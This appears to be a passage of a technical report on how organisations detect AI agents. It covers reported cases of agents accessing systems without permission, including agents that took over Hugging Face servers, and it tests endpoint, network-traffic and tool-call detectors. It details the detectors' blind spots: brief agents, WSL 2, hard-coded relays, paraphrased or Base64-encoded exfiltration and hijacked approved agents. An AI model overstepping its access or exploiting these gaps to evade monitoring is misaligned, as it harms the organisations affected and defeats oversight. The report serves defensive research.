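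The agents got in with credentials and connection settings that the organisations had left exposed, or through cloud accounts with excessive permissions. Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* notes that they did not necessarily have to defeat sophisticated security systems. In that respect, the cases resemble the Drift thefts and the May episode at Hugging Face more than the July break-in. A record of the addresses the Drift integration normally used might have exposed the thieves, but a company probably has no such record for an exposed credential it has forgotten.

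The finding is hard to judge because CERT-In's advisory doesn't name the organisations or the developers, or say how many organisations were involved, so "none" could mean none of three or none of thirty. The press accounts don't give dates of access, so it is impossible to calculate the delays.

NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* mentions two rules that show why late discovery matters. Indian organisations must report a cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it, so an organisation that notices nothing has no deadline to meet. CERT-In also advises keeping logs for at least 180 days. If a developer reports an intrusion after three months, an organisation that deletes its logs after 30 days can no longer check what the agent read and has to rely on the developer's account.

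The same advisory covers criminals who used publicly available AI tools to attack Indian organisations for money. CERT-In found this activity through its own threat hunting, which means searching for signs of intruders without waiting for an alarm. The tools cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours, according to NDTV. At that speed, even Hugging Face's two days would be too slow to prevent the damage.

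### Comparing the delays

| Case | First access | Who noticed, and from which record | Time from first access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, user accounts | 26 May | OpenAI, which described the access on 26 August | Up to 92 days |
| Hugging Face, production systems | 11 July | Hugging Face, from its security tools, probably on 13 July | About 2 days |
| The same break-in, noticed by OpenAI | 11 July | OpenAI, from credentials in the agents' files and Hugging Face's reply, on 20 July | 9 days |
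| Three organisations reached by Claude | Possibly April | Anthropic, which reviewed test runs and disclosed the access on 30 July | At least 91 days to disclosure, if April is right |
| Indian organisations | No date given | AI developers, from internal reviews that they reported to CERT-In before mid-October | Unknown |

NDTV counts a breach of an Australian government system as the same kind of incident, but does not say when it happened or who discovered it.

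The delays of two and nine days run until somebody at a company understood what had happened, while those of around three months run until publication and may overstate the time to discovery. Still, the only intrusion that a victim is known to have caught was the one in which the agents took over its servers. Where agents only used valid credentials, the developers provided the information.

### Which intrusions the developers report

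CERT-In's finding is a poor guide to how often victims notice intrusions, because developers supplied the cases. It does not imply a detection rate of zero. Suppose agents break into 100 organisations. Thirty notice and shut the intruder out, but they take it for an ordinary hacker, since nothing in their logs points to an AI developer, and they tell nobody. Of the other 70 intrusions, the developers find 20 in their reviews and report them. The reports then contain 20 cases, none of which the victim noticed, although 30% of all victims noticed. The reports could look exactly the same if no victim had noticed.

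The example assumes that developers rarely report intrusions that victims cut short. An agent that loses access after a minute may have read nothing worth reporting, and a reviewer searching for successful break-ins may classify the run as a failure. A thorough review would still find some of these cases, because the transcript shows the access whether or not the victim reacted. If the developers who contacted CERT-In searched that thoroughly and reported everything they found, a complete absence of alarms would be real evidence that victims seldom notice. The public accounts of the advisory do not describe how the developers searched.

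In the example, neither side noticed the remaining 50 intrusions, so they appear in no report. The number of known cases therefore understates the total, and nobody can tell by how much.

Hugging Face's case came to light differently, because the company announced the break-in before it knew who was responsible. It is not a typical victim, since it has its own security team and a language model that sorts its alerts, and it chose to publish when many companies would have kept quiet. Its detection of the break-in shows that existing tools can catch an agent that attacks the machines they monitor, but not how often they do.

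The developers could provide a better estimate of how often organisations detect the agents. Their transcripts also include failed attempts, so they could ask every organisation their agents tried to enter whether it had raised an alarm before the developers contacted it. The share that had would be the detection rate, at least for attempts that the developers' reviews can find.

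## Finding agents on the endpoint: the Agent Detector experiment

OpenAI and Anthropic could search their agents' records because they knew which agents they had started. Many companies don't know which agents are running on their own laptops. An employee can install a coding agent in minutes, or write a few dozen lines of code that call a model and run the commands it returns, without telling the IT department. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published a test of whether software on a Windows computer can find these unapproved agents. They focus mainly on employees who aren't hiding anything and may not know that the company has a policy.

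### Behavioural twins

An agent seems to have the kind of distinctive behaviour that EDR looks for: it keeps a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages. Canale and Soulis argue that too many ordinary programs do the same. They describe the footprint of a running program p as a pair:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

The first part, β(p), is the program's behaviour. It covers which processes start which others, what files they touch, and the number, duration, timing and volume of their connections. The second part, ι(p), is identity, meaning any text that names a product or service, such as a publisher, package or host name. Generic names like python.exe count as behaviour because they indicate the kind of process but not the product.

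Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). A detector f that reads only behaviour gets the same input from both, so f(a) = f(b). If a is an agent and b is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about its twin.

The experiment includes such a pair. A Python script opens an encrypted connection to Anthropic's API, sends a request every five seconds and passes a harmless command to an open shell each time. The same script is ordinary automation if it contacts PyPI, the public index of Python packages, instead of Anthropic. Only the name of the remote service changes, while the processes, the shell and the timing of the requests stay the same.

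Canale and Soulis rightly call their proof trivial. What matters more in practice is that many harmless programs on a developer's computer come close to being twins. For example, the command "npm install" downloads packages over an encrypted connection and runs their installation scripts in a shell, and the code editor VS Code keeps connections open while its built-in terminal runs commands.

The argument doesn't rule out behavioural detectors that use timing. A real model sends its answer in small pieces, and an agent often runs its next command as soon as the answer ends. A package index produces no such pattern. Canale and Soulis accept that a detector could use this timing, which counts as behaviour under their definition, but they did not test one. Their experiment could not have shown the difference, because the synthetic agents called the model services with invalid keys and received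 error messages instead of streamed answers. The results therefore count only against simple rules about processes and connections.

### From a connection to a model service

Agent Detector, the open-source program that Canale and Soulis built, uses identity first and behaviour second. Its catalogue lists 39 AI tools and 184 entries for services through which agents reach models. Known products are fairly easy to recognise by their file names, installation folders or publishers. For a home-made script, which has none of these, a scan works as follows:

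1. The detector reads Windows' list of running processes and its table of open connections. The table links each connection to a process and a remote address, but it doesn't contain the name of the remote host.
2. It looks for the name in the DNS cache, where Windows keeps its recent translations of host names into addresses. If api.openai.com was recently translated into the address at the other end of the connection, the detector attributes the connection to OpenAI.
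3. If the cache doesn't help, the detector checks whether the address lies in a range that a provider reserves for its models. Anthropic publishes such ranges.
4. If the process is connected to a model service and isn't a browser, the detector looks for a shell or an interpreter among the processes it started, and among those that they started in turn. If it finds one, it reports a probable agent.
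5. If the finding is reliable enough and the tool isn't approved, the user sees a notice and has to acknowledge it. The detector records this but blocks nothing.

In the example, the script that contacts Anthropic passes steps 3 and 4, so the detector reports it. The otherwise identical script is connected to PyPI, which isn't in the catalogue, so the detector doesn't check it for a shell.

The reliability of a finding depends on how the detector identified the service. An address in a reserved range is enough for medium confidence, the threshold for showing the notice. A match through the DNS cache alone gives low confidence if the address belongs to a shared content-delivery network, so the detector must also find the shell before it shows the notice.

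Some agents use a model on the same computer or go through a relay, a server that forwards their requests to a model provider. For these, the detector also checks the ports that local models normally use and the settings that redirect an agent to another server. It never reads prompts or files. In production, it would scan every hour. A scan took about 154 milliseconds in the test, so this would hardly slow a laptop.

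### The bench and its results

Canale and Soulis tested the detector on one Windows 11 workstation. They wrote 12 synthetic agents, which contacted model services or a local imitation of one. Most ran shell commands, and one controlled a browser. They also tested three AI components that were not agents by themselves, such as a script that called a model but had no tools. The nine benign workloads included three behavioural twins and five ordinary programming tasks. Each case ran five times with standard user rights and five times with administrator rights.

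For comparison, Canale and Soulis ran three simple rules on the same cases. One searched for the file names of known AI tools. The other two were behavioural rules that looked for an encrypted web connection and a shell, and one of them also required the connected program to be an interpreter such as Python. The table shows the results with standard user rights. A case counts as flagged if it was flagged in most of its five runs.

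| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Benign workloads flagged, of 9 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known file names | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Interpreter with a connection and a shell | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Any program with a connection and a shell | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and "npm install". They missed the agent that used a local model and the one that controlled a browser. The narrower rule also missed an agent running on a renamed copy of Node.js, because it no longer recognised the interpreter. Outside the bench, the broader rule correctly flagged Claude Code on the same workstation, but it also flagged VS Code and the Windows desktop.

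Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its reliability. The tool found two of the agents in only three of five runs, for a total of 56 detections in 60 attempts. With administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents. Canale and Soulis traced the miss to the timing of the scans rather than the extra rights.

The definition of success was also generous. It counted two agents, the one with the browser and one that connected only intermittently, for which the detector established that a program was communicating with a model but not that it was acting on the computer. The detector reported the same about the script without tools, which was not an agent. If only findings of a probable agent count, the result is 10 of 12.

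Canale and Soulis had also corrected the detector after seeing its mistakes on the bench. An early version flagged a harmless loop of commands because the loop had inherited a setting that pointed to a model service. The next version missed all four agents whose providers used shared delivery networks, because it looked up names in the DNS cache in the wrong form. Canale and Soulis had first blamed missing user rights, but the agents went undetected even with administrator rights. The final version handles all these cases, but since it was corrected using them, they no longer show how it would handle new ones.

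An AI coding agent ran the experiment, and this setup caused an error. Agent Detector attributed one of the test programs to the coding agent because the agent had started it. Canale and Soulis then started each case through a short-lived launcher to break that link.

The absence of false alarms is the least certain result. With only nine benign workloads, the exact 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate extends to about 34%, and even that assumes a random sample of what people run, which this was not. None of the workloads both called a model and ran commands the model had not chosen. A build script that uses a model to write release notes would do both, and Agent Detector would probably misreport it as an agent, though a company might still want to know about the script.

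Precision also depends on the mix of cases, as in Axelsson's calculation. More than half of the cases in the table were agents. If only one program in a hundred were an agent and the narrower behavioural rule kept its detection and false-alarm rates, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Real workloads should produce fewer false alarms than a bench with three purpose-built twins, but the rate would have to fall a great deal before anyone could use the rule to interrupt employees. Canale and Soulis therefore propose a silent trial on real laptops.

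### What the detector missed

Most failures were related to timing. The bench scans began seconds after each agent started, while its provider's name was still in the DNS cache. Windows deletes the name after a few minutes at most, and an agent that keeps its connection open doesn't need to look it up again.

Canale and Soulis measured this with agents that held connections to four providers on shared delivery networks. They scanned every 15 seconds for six minutes and repeated the test three times. All the connections stayed open, but the detector could not attribute any of them to a provider after 295 seconds. It could attribute the OpenAI connection for no more than a minute, and in one repetition it never did.

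Hourly scans would do much worse. If an agent keeps one connection open for an hour and its provider's name stays in the cache for five minutes, a scan at a random moment has a one in twelve chance of finding the name there. OpenAI's name stays for only one minute, which lowers the chance to one in sixty. All programs share the cache, so another program looking up the same name would raise these odds. Agents that reconnect often are easier to identify. When the test agents closed their connections after each call, the detector attributed 25 of the 31 connections it found open.

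Intermittent agents cause a different problem, because their connection may be closed when the scan runs. One synthetic agent made a call to Anthropic every ten seconds and closed its connection five seconds after each call. In 40 scans at random intervals, the detector reported the agent 15 times. It caught the connection and a shell at the same moment in only four scans.

Repeated scans make up for much of this when an agent works all day. If each scan has a 38% chance of success and the scans are independent, eight hourly scans have a 98% chance of finding the agent. But behind a shared delivery network, the detector must see both the connection and the shell, as it did in the four successful scans, and the chance of finding the agent in eight scans falls to 57% at best. An agent that runs for five seconds and exits will almost always escape detection, and the detector missed the one in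 the test. Software that continuously records every program start and connection would be better at catching such agents, though it produces far more data.

The detector missed other agents for reasons unrelated to time. It found an agent that used an unfamiliar relay when the relay's address was in a standard setting, but missed one that had the address written into its own code. The behavioural rules flagged the missed agent and would have flagged the other one too.

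The detector also missed an agent running in WSL 2, a Linux environment inside Windows. WSL 2 runs in a virtual machine, so its processes and connections don't appear in Windows' tables. In the Cowork demonstration, the same kind of boundary would have hidden the upload command from EDR.

### Why a hijacked agent passes the check

Canale and Soulis looked for agents that a company hasn't approved and did not test hijacked ones. Their notation can be extended to hijacked agents, but the extension below is an inference from their definitions, not an experimental result.

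An approved agent that has read an attacker's instructions still runs the same program and uses the same model service, so an identity check that approved it before must still approve it. Agent Detector shows no notice to a user whose agents are all approved.

The hijacked agent may also start the same processes and open the same connections at the same pace. Then β(h) = β(a), so x(h) = x(a), and no detector that reads only this footprint can distinguish the theft from the agent's normal work, however it combines behaviour with identity. A detector could still tell twins apart by the name of the remote service, but here that name is the same too.

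The mail-order company's agent fits this description when an injected ticket makes it look up the wrong customer. This lookup differs from a normal one only in which customer the agent asks for, and a record of processes and connections doesn't include that.

Some hijackings are easier to notice. MITRE's *Local AI Agent*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, notes that whoever controls an agent's behaviour gains the agent's access. Using that access to install programs or take over other accounts changes β. OpenAI's agents changed β this way on Hugging Face's servers, and conventional tools there raised alarms. Sending data to an unfamiliar server changes ι. Agent Detector would probably not report the new connection, because it only looks for AI services, but EDR would record it. However, a coding agent normally contacts so many servers that one more may not stand out.

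In the Claude Cowork upload, the only new identity was the account. Widening ι to include the account would make the two runs differ. Agent Detector could not make this check because, to protect employees' secrets, it records only the names of settings that contain API keys, not the keys themselves. A proxy would have to compare the keys.

A thief who uses a stolen token from his own computer leaves no footprint to examine at all.

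### Microsoft Defender's list of local agents

Microsoft has added a similar search to Defender, its EDR product. In June, Shteinberg (2026) announced in *The next frontier in endpoint security* that a preview version could find more than 20 types of agents on Windows and macOS. By October the number had risen to 60, according to JC's *Microsoft apresenta nova abordagem para proteger organizações contra riscos de agentes* (2026).

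Defender works from a list of supported products, which Microsoft names in its documentation and which includes Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT Desktop. Canale and Soulis quote a later version of the documentation, in which Microsoft explains that Defender identifies an agent when it observes the agent's process running. They conclude that this search does not cover home-made scripts. Agent Detector can find some of these scripts because its catalogue includes services as well as products, but someone has to keep both lists up to date. The bench did not include Defender, so it is unclear which tool would find more agents on real laptops.

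Microsoft Defender has more information about the products it recognizes. For each agent, it lists the user, the computer, the configured MCP servers and whether the agent may act without asking for approval. An exposure map shows what the agent could reach. In Shteinberg's example, ChatGPT Desktop has no cloud permissions of its own, but it runs on a computer with access to an Amazon cloud account that contains stored files and an encryption key. If that agent were hijacked, security staff could quickly see which data was at risk.

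The list itself would not show that a hijacking had happened. Microsoft stated in the June documentation that discovery of local agents included no alerts. Companies can write their own alert rules, and Shteinberg suggests one that triggers when a new agent with risky settings appears on the computer of someone with extensive access. This could prevent some thefts, but it would not show what an approved agent is doing.

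Defender also counts all of a user's sessions with one type of agent on one computer as a single agent, so Claude Code running in 15 project folders appears as one entry. This is convenient for an inventory, but if a malicious file hijacks the agent in one folder, the same entry covers the hijacked session and the 14 unaffected ones.

Microsoft has a separate feature against prompt injection, called runtime protection. It uses hooks, which are points in an agent's work where another program can step in. According to pisinger's *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, hooks let Defender check the prompt, the planned tool call and the tool's output before the agent acts. Without them, Defender can monitor only the later behaviour on the computer, with less context. Runtime protection therefore uses information that x(p) leaves out, and could in principle distinguish two runs with the same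 footprint. Shteinberg gives no detection or false positive rates for it.

It also covered far fewer agents than discovery did. In June, Microsoft listed only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent as supported through hooks. For some agents without hooks, Defender can instead inspect the traffic to the model, according to Appel's *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*. This doesn't work if the agent accepts only its provider's own certificate or uses HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's transfer protocol. A company could therefore find an agent in Defender's list but be unable to check the instructions it follows.

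## Inferring agent behaviour from encrypted traffic: the ANT dataset

Canale and Soulis did not test whether the timing of an agent's messages could reveal it. Researchers in encrypted traffic analysis can't read a packet's content, so they train a classifier, a program that assigns labels, on each packet's size, direction and time. If this worked for hijacked agents, a company could look for theft without decrypting traffic or installing software on every computer.

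*ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) provides the traffic of 3,114 agent runs and tests 13 existing classifiers on it. Some classifiers caught most of the malicious runs, but in those runs the agent's own operator had asked for the attack, which is a different problem from theft by a hijacked agent.

### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption makes a message unreadable but barely changes its length. For the ciphers that web connections normally use,

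size(encrypted) = size(original) + C

where C is a small constant. If one piece of text is eight bytes longer than another, it is still eight bytes longer after encryption. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and many services send each piece as soon as it is ready. An observer on the network therefore gets a series of sizes and pauses that depends on the words in the answer and the speed of the model. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, point out that this is not a flaw in the encryption itself, which inherently exposes sizes and times.

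Agents add a coarser pattern because they alternate between model calls and tools. Li and colleagues illustrate this with Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. When the agent searches the web, Claude Code passes the search to the model provider, so most of the traffic runs between the user's computer and the provider. When the agent fetches a page, the user's computer looks up the site's address and downloads the page, which adds new connections and a burst of incoming data. An observer can therefore tell a search from a page fetch without decrypting the traffic. But the observer learns little about what the provider did during the search, just as ShadowLeak's victims could not have seen the pages that OpenAI's servers opened.

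The grouping of packets is more informative than their total volume. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise which of ten language models had produced an answer. It was right 95.7% of the time with 168 measurements of the traffic, 94.2% with only the measurements of bursts (unbroken series of packets in one direction), and 30.2% with only total volumes and directions, compared with 10% for guessing. A firewall's flow metadata usually consists of such totals, so most companies would need additional sensors that record individual packets.

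### Topics, agents and occupations

McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether an eavesdropper could identify people who ask a chatbot about a particular topic. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering, mixed with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then projected the results to a network where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned money laundering. In that projection, an eavesdropper could identify at least 5% to 20% of the target conversations for 17 of the models, with no false alarms.

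The researchers advise reading these projections conservatively because they extrapolated from a much smaller test. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini show how much depends on a few errors. Its projected precision is 100% if the eavesdropper settles for catching 20% of the target conversations, but 10.5% if he wants to catch half. The lower precision corresponds to a false positive rate of about 1 in 2,300, which would be a single false alarm if the test used a fifth of the unrelated questions.

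Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, applied the method to agents. Their system, AgentPrint, analyses the traffic between a user and GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that run on OpenAI's servers. An agent that generates an image, for example, first sends a description, then pauses, and then produces a large burst of data. AgentPrint recognised which of five kinds of activity was under way with 94.1% accuracy. It recognised which of 50 agents the person was using with 86.7% accuracy, as long as the person used no agents outside those 50.

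Zhang and colleagues then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. The system chose three of 12 occupational groups for each person. Its choices included the correct group 73.9% of the time for simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, and 69.1% of the time for 49 real participants, based on which agents they preferred. Three random guesses would include the correct group 25% of the time.

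Traffic analysis can therefore reveal a good deal about services, topics and activities. In each of these experiments, however, the classifier had examples of every answer it had to recognise, and different answers produced different traffic. A theft may be unlike any example the classifier has seen, and it may produce the same traffic as legitimate activity.

### How Li and colleagues recorded the runs

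The ANT (Agent Network Traffic) dataset covers five combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with three different models, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Qwen Code with a Qwen model. The agents worked on 20 tasks in five scenarios. Four scenarios are ordinary work (programming and data analysis, general questions, scientific evidence, and operating applications). The 17 tasks in these four scenarios come from published benchmarks and include fixing bugs in real software and checking scientific claims.

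The remaining scenario, cybersecurity misuse, has three tasks:

- **Malicious code:** the agent writes programs that carry out attack techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.
- **Sandbox evasion:** the agent runs Python code in a restricted environment and tries to get around the restrictions.
- **Web attacks:** the agent attacks OWASP Juice Shop, an online shop that security trainers built with deliberate flaws.

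Li and colleagues gave each run its own virtual network to separate its packets from those of other runs. A language model used the agent's log to label each step, for example as a search or an SQL injection (an attack that inserts commands into a database query). The classifiers received only packet headers, sizes, directions and times. Li and colleagues masked the addresses so that the classifiers could not memorise where each task's traffic went. A company's firewall would have the addresses, so in that respect the test is harder than detection in practice. But the address would not have helped detect the Cowork upload, because the file went to the same host as approved traffic.

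None of the 13 classifiers was designed for agents. Five classify each connection separately and then combine the results. The other eight analyse a run's packets as one sequence. They come from website fingerprinting, a technique for identifying which site someone is visiting through an encrypted connection. One of them, Deep Fingerprinting, uses only the direction (outgoing or incoming) of each of the first 5,000 packets, not their sizes or times.

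### Separating misuse from ordinary work

The test set contained 189 benign runs and 20 malicious ones, so a program that always answered "benign" would have an accuracy of 0.904. All 13 classifiers reached at least that accuracy, but seven detected fewer than half of the malicious runs.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Malicious runs caught, of 20 | Benign runs flagged, of 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" | 0.904 | 0 | 0 |
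| AWF | 0.904 | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 0.923 | 4 | 0 |
| YaTC, NetMamba | 0.928 | 5 each | 0 |
| TFusion, TrafficFormer | 0.933 | 6 each | 0 |
| Var-CNN | 0.943 | 8 or 9 | At most 1 |
| NetCLR | 0.952 | At least 10 | At most 10 |
| BAPM | 0.957 | At least 11 | At most 9 |
| TMWF | 0.962 | At least 12 | At most 8 |
| ARES | 0.971 | At least 14 | At most 6 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 0.976 | 17 | 2 |
| Tik-Tok | 0.981 | At least 16 | At most 4 |

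The limits in the table follow from the accuracies. Tik-Tok misclassified four runs in total, so it missed at most four malicious ones. AWF correctly flagged three malicious runs and wrongly flagged three benign ones, so it had the same accuracy as the program that labels every run benign.

Detection depended heavily on the kind of misuse. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer caught nearly all the web attacks but none of the malicious code or sandbox evasion. Tik-Tok, NetCLR, ARES and BAPM did fairly well on all three tasks. These comparisons rest on only 20 test runs across the three tasks.

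Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what each attack does on the network. An agent that attacks a website scans its pages and sends many requests to find a weakness, so the attack itself is traffic. An agent that writes a malicious program exchanges text with a model, as it does when it writes a harmless one. The intention is in the text, which the classifier can't read. Only indirect signs remain visible, such as repeated attempts to get around a restriction and the additional model calls these require.

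This probably also explains why the five classifiers that judge single connections did so poorly. A malicious run had 132 connections on average, and three of the five classifiers labelled each run by a majority vote over its connections. If a coding agent makes a few unusual connections among dozens of ordinary model calls, the majority vote misses them. In a web attack, by contrast, many of the connections go to the target.

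But the classifiers may have done well on web attacks because they learned to recognise Juice Shop instead of attacks. All the web attacks targeted Juice Shop, and none of the 17 benign tasks used it. Website fingerprinting recognises sites by the pattern of their pages, which remains even when the addresses are masked. Recording ordinary shopping sessions in Juice Shop would show which they learned.

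### From 209 test runs to 10,000 real ones

Nearly one in ten of the test runs was malicious, a far larger share than a company should expect. Suppose a company's agents complete 10,000 runs, of which 10 are malicious, and it uses Deep Fingerprinting, with a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.011. On average it would produce

- 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 true alarms
- 9,990 × 0.011 ≈ 110 false alarms

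The precision is 8.5 / (8.5 + 110), or about 7%, compared with 89% in the test set, where 17 of the classifier's 19 alarms were real.

Even the 7% precision is a rough estimate, because the false positive rate is based on two errors in 189 benign runs. The exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.13% to 3.8%, which gives a precision between 2% and 40% if recall is unchanged.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.085%. Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier's rate is that low would take around 3,500 benign test runs with no false alarms. ANT has 2,698 benign runs, and most of them went into training.

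TFusion might be more useful than Deep Fingerprinting despite its lower recall, but the test set is too small to show which classifier a company should prefer. TFusion caught only 6 of the 20 malicious runs but raised no false alarms in 189 runs. If it kept this up over 10,000 runs, the company would get three alarms, all real, and a small security team could investigate each one thoroughly. But the result is also consistent with a false positive rate of up to 1.9%, which would mean about 190 false alarms.

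### Recognising the task and its steps

A company might instead check whether an agent is doing the kind of work it is supposed to do. A support agent that started behaving like a programmer would be suspicious even if the classifier had never been trained on attacks. Li and colleagues did not test this directly, but they tested whether the classifiers could tell the five scenarios apart. The most accurate classifier, NetMamba, was right in 72.7% of cases, and the least accurate in 43.1%. Always choosing the most common scenario would have been right in 34.4%.

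The classifiers often confused scientific evidence tasks with general questions, since an agent searches, reads and summarises in both. Giving them only the traffic to the model raised average accuracy across eight classifiers by 5.6 percentage points, which suggests that the other traffic was partly noise. Removing the traffic to the model lowered accuracy by 4.3 points.

Individual steps were harder to recognise. Li and colleagues sorted the steps into 47 groups, and the eight website fingerprinting classifiers identified the right group in 36% to 46% of cases. Most of their correct answers came from the ten most common groups, such as searches and page downloads. On the other 37 groups combined, no classifier can have been right more than about 15% of the time. These groups include data extraction and attempts to use credentials, which would be among the most relevant steps in a theft.

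### What a test of hijacked agents would need

In all three misuse tasks, the operator told the agent to carry out the attack. This resembles an employee using a company's agent to break into a website, which a company has good reason to look for. But none of the tasks involved an attacker hijacking the agent or stealing its operator's data. In a hijacked run, the operator asks for approved work and the attacker adds a theft to it, so most of the traffic would still be ordinary.

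A test of such thefts would need pairs of runs with the same agent, model and task, one with clean input and one with injected instructions. Otherwise a classifier could score well by recognising the task, as it may have done with Juice Shop. The researchers would also have to check whether each injection led to a theft, since agents sometimes ignore the injected instructions. *Silent Egress* (2026) uses the observed network traffic to decide whether data leaked, because an agent can send data out through a tool call and still return a normal answer.

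The thefts should also use different routes. If the agent sends data to an unfamiliar server, it opens a new connection, much as it does when it fetches a page. A classifier might detect this, but a firewall would record the new address anyway. A large upload to an approved service would change the volume and bursts of traffic. If the mail-order company's agent put the wrong customer's address in a reply, the traffic would hardly change. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), attacks on MCP tool calls mainly change the content and leave the traffic's structure intact, which favours detectors that can read the tool calls. If that is right, the results for malicious code are a better guide to hijacked agents than those for web attacks.

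The test runs should differ from the training runs in the ways real work changes over time. Li and colleagues randomly split each task's runs into training and test sets. Their 3,114 runs covered only 659 different assignments, so many of the test runs probably repeated an assignment from the training set. A company can't expect its traffic to match the training data this closely after it updates its agent or changes the model.

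Pouryousef and colleagues measured the effect of one such change by recording teams of agents working on ten kinds of task. In some runs the agents communicated directly, and in others a central planner coordinated them. When the training and test runs used the same arrangement, the classifier recognised the task 83% of the time. When the arrangements differed, it was right only 52% of the time, although the tasks and the language model were the same. A company that reorganised its agents would therefore have to record new traffic and retrain its classifier.

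### The privacy cost

Li and colleagues present traffic analysis as a way to audit agents without inspecting private content. This spares employees from having someone read all their prompts, but the experiments on topics and occupations show how much an employer could infer from the traffic alone. An employee who regularly uses a medical agent may reveal an illness, and one who asks about employment law may reveal a dispute with the company. The employer could also run a new classifier on old recordings, for a purpose that nobody mentioned when the monitoring began. Li and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could use the same methods to infer private activities.

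False alarms make the problem worse. In the example with 10,000 runs, security staff would have to investigate about 110 harmless ones. They can't tell from the traffic whether an alarm is real, so they would probably have to read the agent's log, including the prompts. The company would then be reading private content after all, mostly from people who had done nothing wrong.

The monitoring would also be incomplete. Canale and Soulis point out that a company's network sensors cannot observe laptops outside the corporate network or models that run locally, whereas a search on the computer itself can cover both. Monitoring intrudes less on privacy for an agent like the mail-order company's, which runs on a server and has one narrow job. An observer could learn little about any employee from its traffic, but might still learn what customers are writing about.

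After McDonald and Bar Or reported the leak, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, while several other providers declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each piece of an answer, so that its size reveals less about the words. In a test with a model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the classifier's score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 97.5% to 92.9%. The fix hinders an employer's monitoring as well as eavesdropping by strangers on the same network. Sending messages of equal size at fixed intervals would offer much stronger protection, but it would slow answers, increase traffic and leave a company's classifier with very little to analyse.

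## Reading the tool calls: detection from content and sequence

Packet sizes and times reveal little about what an agent has asked a tool to do. A company that runs its own agents can record the requests by placing a gateway between the agents and their MCP servers. The gateway is a program that passes messages on and stores the tool's name, the arguments and the response for each call. A detector that reads this record might notice that the mail-order company's agent looked up the wrong customer.

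In May 2026, Sultan Zavrak tested such detectors in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, training classifiers to label whole sessions of tool calls as benign or attacked.

### From tool calls to a graph

Zavrak illustrates the method with a theft in two calls. The agent reads a sensitive file with a tool called read_file and sends the contents out with another called send_email. His program turns the session into a graph, a set of points joined by links:

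1. Each call becomes a point, called a node, which holds the tool's name, the arguments and the response.
2. The program links each call to the next one, so the file read is linked to the email.
3. It adds a data-flow link if text from an earlier response appears in the arguments of a later call. It searches for the first 50 characters of the response, and for any of the first five words that has more than four characters.

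Suppose the file begins "Salaries 2026: Ahmed 41200, Baker 38900". If the agent pastes this into the email, the program finds the text in the arguments of send_email and adds the data-flow link. If the agent instead writes "two employees earn about 40,000 each", the program adds no link, although the email reveals much the same information. It also misses encoded copies, so the Base64 trick from ShadowLeak would have worked here too. To avoid chance matches, the program skips responses of more than 1,000 characters, so an agent could email most ordinary documents word for word without creating a data-flow link. The program would, however, add a link for an innocent email that mentions Ahmed.

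The classifiers take numbers as input, and Zavrak tried two ways of producing them. The first uses only metadata: the tool's name, the length of the response and a hash of the arguments. A hash is a number computed from a text. Identical texts have the same hash, but similar texts have unrelated ones. The second uses the content, which a small language model converts into sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. Each call gets one embedding for its arguments and one for its response, based on the first 512 characters of each.

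### What AUROC measures

Each classifier gives a session a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the quality of the scores without fixing this threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked session scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half:

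AUROC = P(attacked score > benign score) + ½ × P(equal scores)

If two attacked sessions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the attacked session scores higher in three of the four attacked-benign pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because each pair contains one session of each kind, AUROC doesn't depend on how rare attacks are. This makes it convenient for comparing classifiers, but it doesn't measure precision.

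### The results on unseen tasks

Zavrak's main dataset was RAS-Eval, a public benchmark with 80 tasks involving calendars, alarms, files, databases and web searches. It contains 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones with at least one tool call. In the attacked sessions, an attacker replaced a tool's arguments, falsified its response or, in 82% of cases, did both. The table shows how the classifiers performed on tasks missing from their training data.

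| Classifier | Input | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT, a graph network | Metadata | 0.640 | Not given | Not given |
| GAT | Content | 0.891 | 83% | 18% |
| GraphSAGE, another graph network | Content | 0.917 | 77% | 11% |
| Neural network without links | Content | 0.896 | 77% | 14% |
| Logistic regression | Content | 0.917 | 87% | 13% |
| Random forest | Content | 0.974 | 97% | 19% |
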